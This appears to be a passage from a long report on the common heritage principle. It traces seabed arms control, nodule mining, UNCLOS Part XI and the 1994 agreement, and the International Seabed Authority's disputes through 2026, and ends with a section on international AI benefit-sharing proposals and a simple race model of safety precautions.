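There is little sign that anyone badly wanted the weapons the treaty banned. Someone had evidently considered putting missiles in capsules on the seabed, but by 1967 the United States had 41 submarines that could launch nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union was building a comparable fleet. Unlike a submarine, a missile fixed to the seabed could not move away from an enemy or return to port for repairs, and an enemy who found it could destroy or even steal it. The treaty therefore banned an inferior substitute for missile submarines, which both countries kept. FAS's *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty* records review conferences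 in 1983 and 1989 and a decision in 1992 that no more were necessary.

### How much metal, and how soon

Pardo's hopes for mining depended on manganese nodules, dark lumps about the size and shape of potatoes that lie on the deep ocean floor. They contain nickel, copper and cobalt as well as manganese. Pardo took his figures from a 1965 book by John Mero, who estimated how long the Pacific's nodules would last at the 1960 rate of world consumption.

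| Metal | Amount in Pacific nodules | Supply from nodules | Supply from known reserves on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion tons | 400,000 years | 100 years |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion tons | 150,000 years | 100 years |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion tons | 200,000 years | 40 years |
| Copper | 7.9 billion tons | 6,000 years | 40 years |

Mero thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth $40 to $100. Pardo told the committee that national appropriation and commercial mining were "imminent", and that by the near future he meant the next ten years.

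The estimates were much less certain than they appear in the table. Pardo put the total weight of Pacific nodules at between 90 billion and 1.7 trillion tons. The manganese figure alone is four times the low estimate for the nodules' total weight, so Mero must have worked from the top of the range. Most nodules are too sparse or too poor in metal to be worth collecting. The richest large field, between Hawaii and Mexico, contains roughly 270 million tonnes of nickel by later estimates, about 2 percent of the figure Pardo gave for the Pacific.

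Pardo was also wrong about the timing. Several groups of companies built test equipment in the 1970s, and one raised about 800 tonnes of nodules in 1978. Metal prices then fell and the groups stopped. Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially by 1994.

The most ambitious seabed mining project of the period was a cover story for a Central Intelligence Agency operation. In 1968 a Soviet submarine armed with nuclear missiles had sunk in the Pacific, in water nearly five kilometres deep. The agency had a huge ship, the *Glomar Explorer*, built to lift it, and the businessman Howard Hughes claimed publicly that the ship was his and would mine nodules. The ship raised part of the submarine in the summer of 1974, while diplomats were in Caracas negotiating the law of the sea, and newspapers revealed the operation in 1975. The cover story was believable because real companies were preparing to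 mine, and it probably made mining look closer than it was.

### Who could claim the seabed

Pardo's warning that countries would claim more of the seabed was better founded. A 1958 convention gave each coastal state the resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed next to its coast. It defined the shelf as reaching to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, as far as anyone could exploit the resources, so the shelf would grow as machines improved. The Japanese lawyer Shigeru Oda concluded that under this definition all the world's seabed was already part of some coastal state's shelf, which would have given whoever governed a small Pacific island the rights to a vast area around it.

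Governments took the most valuable parts of the ocean floor, though they did not divide all of it. The 1982 convention lets each coastal state control the resources within 200 miles of its coast, and farther out where its continental shelf extends beyond that. Nearly all the known offshore oil and gas lies within those limits. States must pay the International Seabed Authority a share of revenue only from the shelf beyond 200 miles, as the chief American negotiator explains in *The United States and the Law of the Sea After UNCLOS III* (Malone 1983). The United States proclaimed its own 200-mile zone in 1983 even though it had rejected the convention. The remaining common heritage was mostly the deep seabed and its nodules, which nobody could yet mine at a profit.

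### From the 1970 declaration to the convention

In December 1970 the General Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, with its resources, was the common heritage of mankind. It said that exploration and mining should be "for the benefit of mankind as a whole". The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, mostly from the Soviet bloc.

The United States voted for the declaration. Senator Claiborne Pell, speaking for his country in the United Nations' *First Committee, 1774th Meeting* (1970), said he had long feared that military and industrial technology would bring conflict to the ocean floor. Earlier that year President Nixon had proposed that countries give up their claims to seabed resources below a depth of 200 metres and share some of the revenue with poor countries. American companies were leaders in offshore drilling, so the United States was offering to give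 up something valuable, but other coastal states wanted to keep their continental shelves.

The declaration left open who would mine the seabed. When the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea began work in 1973, developing countries wanted the new authority to do the mining itself. They feared that if it only sold licences, a few companies from rich countries would take the best sites and learn all the skills. They were also campaigning for a New International Economic Order, a set of changes to world trade and finance that would redistribute wealth. Industrial countries wanted their companies to have secure access to sites on known terms.

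Countries that already exported the same metals were also concerned that unrestricted seabed mining would hold down prices and shrink their markets, as Pardo had warned. Zaire and Zambia relied on copper and cobalt, and Canada, a rich country, exported nickel.

In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, offered a compromise. Private companies and an international mining company would both mine the seabed, and the industrial countries would help the international company get started. Negotiators called this the parallel system, and it became the basis of Part XI, the chapter on the Area in the 1982 convention.

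### The parallel system

The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the clauses dropped in 1994 beside their replacements, so readers can see how the original system would have worked.

A company first needs a government to sponsor it. It then applies for an area large enough for two mines. The company divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value, and the authority keeps one of them.

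Suppose a company has surveyed 170,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. It draws a line across the map and calls the two parts North and South:

- North covers 70,000 square kilometres, with 10 kilograms of nodules per square metre.
- South covers 100,000 square kilometres, with 7 kilograms per square metre.

Each part contains 700 million tonnes of nodules. If the metal content and the cost of mining are also the same, the two parts are equal in value. The company hands over all its data on both, and the authority has 45 days to choose. If the authority chooses North, the company gets the exclusive right to explore and mine South. North becomes a reserved site for the international mining company or for developing countries.

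This is like dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. If the company had made North worth three times as much as South, it would risk being left with South. The authority also gets a surveyed site without paying for the survey. But the method works only if both sides know the same things. If the company had found steep slopes in South and left them out of its data, South could look as good as North, and the authority would have trouble finding out.

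### Money, machines and limits on output

The authority would need ships and engineers to mine the sites reserved for it, so the convention created the Enterprise, the authority's own mining company. It required member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine by providing half the money as interest-free loans and guaranteeing loans for the rest.

The Enterprise also needed equipment and know-how. Every mining contract would oblige the contractor to sell the Enterprise the technology used under the contract, "on fair and reasonable commercial terms", if the Enterprise could not buy something equivalent on the open market. That included designs, manuals and training. If the technology belonged to another firm, the contractor would have to get that firm's written promise to sell it to the Enterprise, or stop using it. Developing countries that wanted to mine a reserved site could make similar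 demands if the Enterprise had not. The obligation would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

To protect mines on land, the authority would also limit how much nickel came from the seabed. For up to 25 years, the ceiling would be

*five years' growth in nickel demand before mining began + 60 percent of the growth after that*

The ceiling was based on the trend in demand, so that one unusual year would not change it. If the world used 600,000 tonnes before the five years began and demand grew by 3 percent a year, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 108,000 tonnes. The Enterprise had first claim on 38,000 of that, and no other mine could produce more than 46,500. The remaining 70,000 tonnes would be enough for one full-sized private mine and half of another. Ten years after the five years ended, the ceiling would be about 239,000 tonnes,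 enough for the Enterprise's share and four full-sized private mines.

Two main bodies would run the system. In the Assembly, every member would have one vote, and important decisions would need a two-thirds majority. The Council would have 36 members and would approve mining plans after a commission of experts had reviewed them. Half its seats would go to regions and half to major consumers of the metals, major investors in seabed mining, major exporters and developing countries with special needs. The Council would decide by two-thirds, by three-quarters or by consensus, depending on the subject.

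Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If it could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt changes. Once three-quarters had ratified them, the changes would bind every member state.

### The American law of 1980

While the conference was still negotiating, the United States passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which President Carter signed in June 1980. The law treated mining nodules, like fishing, as a freedom of the high seas, and disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed. American companies could get licences to explore and permits to mine, but could not begin commercial mining before 1988.

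The act was meant to apply until a treaty was ready, and it provided for benefit sharing. Miners would pay a tax of about 0.75 percent of the value of their metals into a fund, which the United States could use to meet its obligations under a future treaty. West Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan soon passed mining laws of their own.

In September 1982 the United States, Britain, West Germany and France agreed to consult before issuing licences and to help companies settle overlapping claims. By the following spring, according to Malone, the United States was processing applications for ten of the twelve sites that existing groups of companies wanted. In 1984 eight industrial countries agreed not to license a site that another of them had already licensed. Developing countries said mining under these laws would be illegal, because the seabed was already common heritage.

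The companies with American licences did not mine either. The best explanation is the low price of metal, since Part XI did not bind them and they owed nothing to the Enterprise. The dispute over who had the right to mine may also have put off investors. Because low prices would probably have prevented mining anyway, it is hard to credit the common heritage principle with restraining anyone in the 1980s.

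### Why the United States refused

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981. Multinational Monitor (1982) reported that his administration put off negotiations for a year while it reviewed a position that three earlier presidents had negotiated. It returned with six demands but got little of what it wanted. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982). Most of Western Europe and the Soviet bloc abstained, while France, Canada and Japan voted in favour.

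Reagan announced on 9 July 1982 that the United States would not sign. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he accepted most of the convention but objected to the mining rules. The statement and Malone's article together make a serious case against signing.

The main objection was that the rules would leave nothing to share. Nodules on the ocean floor are worthless until somebody spends a lot of money finding and lifting them. A company would have to survey two sites to keep one, sell its technology to a competitor financed by interest-free loans, pay the authority and then perhaps wait for room under the nickel ceiling. Malone thought nobody would invest on those terms without heavy government subsidies. If he was right, poor countries would get no revenue, and those that imported metal would also miss out on lower prices.

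The United States also objected to the voting rules. The Soviet bloc was guaranteed at least three seats on the Council, while the United States was guaranteed one only as long as it was the largest consumer of the metals. The United States would need allies to block any decision that did not require consensus. The review conference could amend the treaty without American consent, although the US Constitution requires the Senate to approve treaties. Reagan also opposed letting national liberation movements share in the proceeds.

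Malone also objected on principle. He wrote that the convention was based on the idea that every country owned an undivided share of the seabed and was entitled to wealth others had produced. He feared governments would then apply the same idea to Antarctica and outer space, as Malaysia soon tried to do.

Malone's argument is weakest in claiming that the miners would owe the authority nothing for what it gave them. A company that plans to spend a billion dollars needs an exclusive right to its site that other countries will respect. No single government can provide such a right beyond its own borders, so the industrial countries had to negotiate a substitute among themselves.

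Reagan conceded that markets did not yet justify mining and that nobody knew when they would. Refusing to sign therefore lost the United States no immediate business, and the convention was not yet preventing any mining. He may also have had wider objections, in which case better mining terms might not have persuaded him to sign. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary for 29 June 1982, where he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". One line in a diary is weak evidence, though, against a public statement that praised the rest of the convention.

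Britain and West Germany also did not sign. In December, a British minister told the House of Lords that parts of the mining system rested on "undesirable principles" (Hansard, 1982).

### What the 1994 agreement changed

By November 1993 sixty countries had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. Nearly all were developing countries. They were about to set up an authority without most of the states that had the money and technology to mine the seabed.

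The UN Secretary-General had begun informal talks on the problem in 1990. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and many developing countries turned to free markets. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement on "implementing" Part XI. President Clinton's message to the U.S. Senate (1994) described it more accurately as containing "legally binding changes". Part XI and the agreement are now treated as one text, and the agreement prevails where they conflict. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) has the full text.

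| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Mines for itself, and members finance its first site | The authority's staff do its work for now; it must start with joint ventures, and no state has to finance it |
| Technology | Contractors must sell it if the Enterprise cannot buy it elsewhere | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures; the authority may ask contractors to help |
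| Output | A ceiling on nickel | No ceiling; trade rules and limits on subsidies apply |
| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus | Consensus if possible, otherwise usually two-thirds, unless a majority in any one group of members objects |
| American seat | Only as the largest consumer | Guaranteed, if it joins, as the largest economy in November 1994 |
| Review | A conference whose changes could bind everyone | No compulsory conference; changes need consensus in the Council |
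| Payments | $1 million a year from the start of the contract, then fixed charges or a share of profits | Rates similar to those for mines on land; the annual fee starts with commercial production |
| Exporters on land | A system of compensation or other help | Help from a fund that depends on surplus mining payments and gifts |

The new voting rule gives three small groups of countries a veto over most of the Council's decisions. The first group has four major consumers or importers of the metals, the second has four of the eight largest investors, and the third has four major exporters. Any three members of one group can block such a decision, even if the other 33 members of the Council support it.

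The rule for approving a mining plan favours the applicant even more. If the commission of experts recommends the plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every group. If all four members of a group vote, two of them can save the plan by opposing rejection. If a government asks for mining rules, the Council must complete them within two years. If it misses that deadline, it must still consider a pending application and approve it provisionally.

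The parallel system survived in a weaker form. An applicant still has to offer two sites, but the company that gave up a reserved site has the first chance to develop it jointly with the Enterprise. If at least 15 years pass without the Enterprise applying to use the site, the company can apply for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

The agreement reaffirmed the common heritage principle and kept the authority's duty to share the benefits, but left the sharing formula to be written later.

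### Whether the changes saved the system or emptied it

Supporters of the agreement say it rescued common heritage. Without it, there would probably have been two systems, one made up of developing countries and few miners, and another in which most miners operated with no duty to share. Germany joined the convention in 1994, Japan and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. In the consolidated text, the head of the International Seabed Authority, Leticia Carvalho, counts 169 states and the European Union as parties and calls this "near-universal adherence".

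Critics think the 1994 agreement gave up too much to rescue the treaty. In 1997 the Indian lawyer R. P. Anand called it the mutilation of an ideal. Developing countries had wanted to take part in mining and learn how to do it, as well as receive payment. The agreement removed the loans and compulsory technology sales that would have made this possible. Developing countries kept a claim to reserved sites, but most could not afford to use them.

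Both views are partly right. The provisions that developing countries gave up had never operated, and most of the states that would have had to pay for them had stayed out. In that sense, developing countries exchanged unused provisions for the membership of richer states. But the critics are right about the promise that remained. The 1982 text would have required rich countries to contribute before anyone made a profit, while the 1994 text requires very little until someone does. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the agreement gained members by reducing the depth of cooperation, so the number of parties is a poor measure of how much any of them has given up.

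The agreement also failed to bring in the United States, the country it was mainly written for. The United States signed it on 29 July 1994, a day after its adoption. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the convention and the agreement in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. The 1980 act remained in force, and the Trump administration turned to it in 2025 to license seabed mining outside the authority.

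## The International Seabed Authority at work, 1994 to 2026

The International Seabed Authority began work in Kingston, Jamaica, in November 1994 with a duty to share the proceeds of mining in the Area. It has never had any proceeds to share, because no company has mined the deep seabed commercially. The authority has not finished the rules that would let one start. In 2025 the United States, which never joined, offered companies another way to get permission to mine.

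### Contracts without mines

The authority adopted rules for exploring nodule fields in 2000 and signed its first contracts the next year. An exploration contract gives its holder the sole right to survey one area for 15 years, and the authority can extend it by five years at a time. By July 2026 the authority had issued 31 of these contracts to 21 contractors, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. Many contractors are public bodies or state companies from countries such as China, Russia, India, France and Germany. Contractors have to train people from developing countries and give the authority their survey data, and these have so far been the main benefits to anyone other than the contractors.

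To sell metal, a contractor needs a second contract, under a set of rules known as the mining code. The Council must adopt the code by consensus, so any of its 36 members can hold it up. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru asked for the code, which triggered the two-year deadline in the 1994 agreement. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code.

The Council tried again to agree on the mining code in July 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) points out that the delegates are regulating an industry that does not yet exist. IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* reports progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and limits on monopolies. Hutchins (2026), in *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*, thought the code was no closer to completion. They may both be right,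 since agreement on a few chapters has little effect until every government accepts the whole code.

Hutchins counts 43 governments, including those of Brazil, Mexico and Britain, that support a moratorium on mining until scientists know more about the damage it would do. They make up about a quarter of the authority's members, which is enough to slow the code but not to guarantee a moratorium. Because the deadline has passed, the Council would have to consider an application even without a code, so campaigners want the Assembly to take a formal position.

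Nauru made its request on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, owns both NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). Both subsidiaries explore reserved sites, which the parallel system keeps for the Enterprise or developing countries. Nauru and Tonga sponsor the contracts but do not own the companies. The reserved sites have given two small states a role in seabed mining, though mostly as partners of a foreign investor. At the July session, delegates also discussed "effective control", the test of who really runs a contractor.

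### What a poor country might receive

Before the authority can share anything, its members have to agree on how much a miner pays and how to divide the money. Negotiators have most often discussed a royalty on the value of the metal in the nodules, at about 2 percent in the first years, while the company recovers its building costs, and about 6 percent later. A share of profits would bring in more when prices were high, but a company can make its profits look small, so the authority would need auditors to check. Negotiators have also discussed an extra charge on contractors that pay little tax at home.

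A mine that raises 3 million dry tonnes of nodules a year would have an annual output worth about $1.5 billion, with typical metal contents and round prices. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assumed a mine of this size when they modelled payments for the authority.

| Metal | Content | Tonnes a year | Price per tonne | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 1.3% | 39,000 | $15,000 | $585 million |
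| Copper | 1.1% | 33,000 | $10,000 | $330 million |
| Cobalt | 0.2% | 6,000 | $35,000 | $210 million |
| Manganese | 28% | 840,000 | $450 | $378 million |

The royalty would be $30 million at 2 percent and $90 million at 6 percent. Under the convention, the authority pays its running costs first. If these came to $15 million, it would have $15 million a year to share at the lower rate and $75 million at the higher one.

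The authority's Finance Committee has compared formulas that use each country's population and income, so that poor people count for more than rich ones. A simple version is:

*weight = average income in all member states ÷ average income in the country*

*share = (population × weight) ÷ (the same product added up for all member states)*

Malawi, a landlocked member, has about 22 million people with an average income of about $600 a year. The average across all members is about $11,000, roughly 18 times as much, so Malawi's weight is about 18 and its people count as 400 million. The weighted total for all members is roughly 25 billion, so Malawi's share is 1.6 percent.

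| How the members divide the money | Malawi's payment at 2% | Malawi's payment at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| By population alone | $46,000 | $230,000 |
| Equally among 169 states | $89,000 | $440,000 |
| By population and income | $240,000 | $1.2 million |

The largest of these payments is about five cents a year for each Malawian. Ten such mines would bring in about 65 cents per person if prices held, but they would also produce 60,000 tonnes of cobalt, around a fifth of recent world output, so prices would fall.

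Lower prices could cost some poor countries more than they received. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined around 220,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2024. At that volume and the price in the table, a 1 percent fall in price would reduce its mines' sales by $77 million, slightly more than a single seabed mine would pay to all the members combined. Any help for such countries would come out of the same small sum.

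African governments have argued for years that the proposed rates are too low, because a mine on land usually pays income tax as well as a royalty. The Finance Committee has also considered putting the money into a common fund for ocean research and training. With sums of this size, a fund might do more good than 169 small payments.

### The American order

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which directed officials to speed up permits for mining the seabed, both in American waters and, under the 1980 act, beyond any country's jurisdiction. Wieffering (2026), in *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*, describes the aim as countering Chinese competition for minerals. Trump also asked for a report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible. The tax that the 1980 act set aside for sharing benefits has lapsed,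 so an American permit holder would currently owe other countries nothing.

The Metals Company applied within a week, through an American subsidiary, TMC USA. It had been planning to apply to the authority that June. Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports that people saw the change as an attempt to avoid the authority and its long negotiations.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles applications for the 1980 act's exploration licences and mining permits. A January 2026 rule lets a company apply for both at once, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *US Moves to Reduce Deep Sea Mining Permit Times* (2026). NOAA checks that an application is complete, then invites public comment and reviews the applicant and the likely environmental effects before deciding.

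TMC USA has two applications, both for parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the rich nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico:

- USA A is for a licence and a permit together. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a notice published on 19 August, declared it fully compliant with the information requirements and opened 60 days of public comment, with an online hearing on 13 October.
- USA B is for exploration only. It covers about 122,000 square kilometres and an estimated 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules, according to *The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*. NOAA has certified it, a further step towards a licence.

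On 30 September, two conservation groups sued over the certification. They say that NOAA kept the application materials from the public, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs.

On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA's decision on the licence and permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 percent that morning (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). NOAA had not announced a decision by 5 December.

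Investors' interest in the seabed is uneven. On 19 November the American government auctioned two leases in its own waters near American Samoa, where the authority has no jurisdiction. Wieffering reports that each sold for the minimum bid of $3 million and that only one of the two registered bidders made an offer.

### Whether common heritage binds a country that did not join

The United States argues that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Because it has never ratified the law of the sea convention, it argues that the older freedom of the high seas applies instead. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States did join, lists navigation, fishing, laying cables and overflight as examples of that freedom. The list does not include mining, but it is not exhaustive.

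A widely accepted practice can also become customary law, which binds every state whether or not it signed a treaty. The American answer relies on an exception for states that object openly and consistently while a customary rule is forming. The United States passed its mining law in 1980, refused to sign the convention in 1982, and kept exploration licences issued under its own law in force after nearly everyone else had joined the authority.

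Opponents argue that the rule is now customary law, pointing to the convention's near-universal membership and the American vote for the 1970 declaration. The United States also signed the 1994 agreement and was a provisional member of the authority until 1998, which weakens its claim to have objected throughout. Samantha Robb of Ocean Vision Legal, quoted in Mexico Business News' *TMC Clears US Permit Hurdle Amid Deep-Sea Mining Debate*, says that mining under one country's licence conflicts with common heritage and bypasses the system for sharing the money.

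The opponents also dispute who would own the metal. Under Article 137 of the convention, nobody may acquire rights to minerals from the Area except through the authority's system, and "no such claim, acquisition or exercise of such rights shall be recognized". American law would treat the miner as the owner, but a court in Germany or Japan, both parties to the convention, might not.

The opponents' strongest argument from custom is that no state may claim the deep seabed as territory, which nearly everyone, including the United States, accepts. It is harder to show that custom also requires a miner to get the authority's permission and pay it. Most states that follow this requirement do so because they signed a treaty, so their conduct is weak evidence that it binds anyone who did not. The United States has also objected to this requirement more consistently than to any other. No court has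 decided whether it is part of custom.

Environmental duties may be easier to enforce. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary international law binds the United States to prevent pollution, take proper care and assess the effects of a mine in advance, whoever owns the nodules. Mining machines stir up clouds of sediment that drift out of the licensed area, so other countries would have grounds to complain. The written law has a gap, however, because the drafters of the 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea left out discharges from seabed mining, assuming that a seabed regime would cover them. Mathlouthi suggests that the authority's Council ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion, which it can do without American consent.

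### The inquiry into the contractors

The authority cannot discipline the United States or TMC USA, so it turned its attention to NORI and TOML, sister companies of TMC USA that hold exploration contracts with the authority. Antsygina writes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the areas TMC USA has applied for overlap substantially with the areas under those contracts. The same group of companies is therefore asking Washington for rights to seabed that it already explores with the authority's permission.

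In July 2025 the Council told the authority's Secretary-General to demand information from contractors that might be breaking their contracts. In March 2026 the Legal and Technical Commission, the authority's committee of experts, singled out NORI and TOML. It asked whether they had acted, directly or indirectly, to appropriate part of the Area outside the convention, and whether they had shared contract data with others. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that the Council also required the inquiry to be fair and to let the contractors and their sponsoring states respond.

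NORI had until 31 May 2026 to answer. Its application to the Seabed Disputes Chamber is dated 30 May, according to the order in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). The chamber, part of the tribunal in Hamburg, hears disputes about the Area. It gave an advisory opinion in 2011 but had never heard a dispute between two sides. NORI and TOML complained that the authority had singled them out without warning and would not explain its legal and factual basis.

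NORI's 15-year contract, which it had gone to court to protect, was also about to end. On 29 June the chamber's president asked everyone to do nothing that might frustrate a later order. The authority interpreted this request broadly and had its experts stop considering NORI's extension, so NORI risked losing the contract while the judges deliberated.

On 18 July the chamber ordered provisional measures to protect the parties' rights until a final judgment. The main results are in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) and in Antsygina's analysis.

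| Matter | What the chamber did on 18 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stopping the inquiry | Refused |
| Blocking its findings | Refused |
| The authority's procedure | Ordered it to follow due process and give NORI the information it needs to answer |
| The power to hear the case | Found that it probably has it, subject to a final ruling |
| Whether the authority acted unlawfully | Left for the main case |
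| Whether NORI or TOML broke its contract | Did not decide |
| Whether mining under American law is legal | Did not decide |

The decision was unanimous. The authority had argued that Article 189 of the convention ruled out the case, because it forbids the chamber to replace the authority's judgement with its own. The judges answered that fair procedure is a separate matter, which they can review. That gives every contractor, including those that have never applied to Washington, some protection against arbitrary treatment.

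The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) calls the orders important for the rule of law, while the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the Orders Delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stresses that they do not prejudge the case. Soon afterwards the Council extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July. TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027, so its extension comes up next. Greenpeace's Louisa Casson has called the litigation a "distraction tactic". Antsygina thinks it is partly strategic but also a genuine defence of contractors' rights, and the unanimous ruling supports the latter point.

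The main case may depend on company law. A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent and its sister companies, so NORI can say that it has not applied for anything in Washington. Judge Kittichaisaree wrote in a declaration that the chamber could later examine whether this was "a misuse of the doctrine of separate legal personality". If the judges accept the separation at face value, any contractor could keep its place in the authority's system while a sister company mined the same area under another country's law.

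### What the authority still controls

The authority has no ships and cannot stop an American miner at sea. It can suspend or end the contracts of NORI and TOML for serious, persistent and wilful violations. The Metals Company evidently values those contracts, since it went to court to protect one while seeking an American permit for much of the same area. An American permit depends on American politics and on other countries' willingness to respect it, so the contracts are useful insurance. Cancelling them would hurt the company but also end most of the authority's influence over it.

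The authority's members also have influence. The parent company is Canadian, and Canada supports a pause. The company has relied on Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor, for its mining ship, and a plant in Japan has processed trial loads of its nodules. All three countries belong to the convention, which obliges them not to recognise rights obtained outside the authority's system. They could block the company's access to the ship, the smelter or finance if they were willing to quarrel with the United States. The 1980 law would also put some of the business beyond their control, because it requires permit holders to mine with American-registered ships and, with exceptions, to process the minerals in the United States.

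For most of the authority's history, states could follow the common heritage rule without holding back, because seabed mining was unprofitable. The United States now plainly wants seabed metals, but it is less certain that anyone can mine them at a profit. The rule did not stop Washington from inviting applications, and if Washington issues a permit, that would show the rule did not restrain the government at all. The rule might still deter banks and buyers who doubt that they would own the metal. In that case, other states' refusal to recognise the title would have done more to restrain mining than the authority itself.

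The authority has the least control over the money. At the 6 percent rate, one mine under an American permit would deprive the members of about $90 million a year. Contractors that had stayed with the authority would then compete against a mine that paid no royalty, which would give them good reason to ask for a lower rate or set up American subsidiaries of their own.

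## How the promise was carried over to AI

Companies and governments now make promises about AI in much the same words that diplomats once used about nuclear power and the Moon. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind's mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone". China's 2023 initiative on AI governance includes "shared benefits" among its three fundamental principles.

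Writers on AI had taken up the idea well before that, to address a practical problem. If whoever builds a very powerful AI can use it for their own ends, everyone else has a reason to build one first or to stop them. A promise that the AI will serve everybody might remove that reason.

### Counting everyone's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute proposed programming a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to do what humanity as a whole would want. The AI would work out what living people would wish for if they knew more, had thought longer and understood themselves better. It would act where those wishes agreed and otherwise leave people alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone would want the AI not to kill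 them, but they might never agree on pizza toppings.

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. He imagined skilled al-Qaeda programmers who feared making a mistake and asked themselves what advice they would give an American atheist writing the same program. He would ignore advice to follow the Quran, so the best they could do was tell him to consult the considered wishes of everyone, including Muslims. To be consistent, they would have to follow that advice themselves.

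Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to settle the question by experiment. They will find it easier to agree to this before they know the result.

Yudkowsky was unsure how far the argument went. He set aside projects run by people who simply wanted to rule the world or were too careless to doubt themselves, although these are the projects most likely to start a fight. He wrote "I honestly don't know" about whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over.

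The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a rule in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "common good principle" is that "Superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity" and should serve widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of an online reading group, Bostrom wanted people to start cooperating early, while nobody knew who would gain most. He also modelled a race in which safety precautions reduce a team's performance, so close rivals are tempted to neglect them.

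One participant in *Superintelligence 28* objected that everybody would support the principle until somebody gained an advantage, and that the leader would then be unlikely to share. The history of the seabed supports this, since governments accepted the common heritage principle easily but quarreled over the terms.

### How much a promise can do

Suppose two sides are racing for a prize worth 100, and each has promised to give the loser half. One of them believes with probability *p* that the winner, whichever side it is, will keep the promise. If the winner shares, each side gets 50. If not, the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. So for that side:

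*value of winning = 50p + 100(1 − p)*

*value of losing = 50p*

*gap = 100(1 − p)*

| | Little trust (p = 0.1) | High trust (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning | 95 | 55 |
| Value of losing | 5 | 45 |
| Gap | 90 | 10 |
| Gap if control is worth another 50 | 140 | 60 |

Now suppose that skipping safety tests would raise this side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and that the side counts the extra danger as a loss of 5. With little trust, it gains a tenth of 90, or 9, by skipping the tests, so it skips them. With high trust, it would gain only 1, so it does the tests.

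The last row adds a benefit the winner cannot share by sending money. A country with a superintelligence might be able to dictate to its rivals, and they would fear that. If giving orders instead of taking them is worth 50, the gap stays at 60 even when trust is high. Skipping the tests is then worth 6, so the side skips them again.

The promise also has to bind both sides. A country might trust its rival completely but secretly plan to keep everything if it wins. It would then compare getting 100 if it wins with getting 50 if it loses, and no promise from the rival could reduce that gap further.

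Yudkowsky's design is meant to address control as well as money, because the AI would take orders from nobody in particular. A rival would still need some way to check that the programmers had built it like that. A reader commented on the Arbital page that giving every living person equal weight takes influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The reader suggested giving each person enough influence to have no reason to defect. Arbital's account now includes a partial answer, a yes-or-no vote on the result based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. The main investors in seabed mining won a similar veto in 1994.

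### Inspectors and joint laboratories

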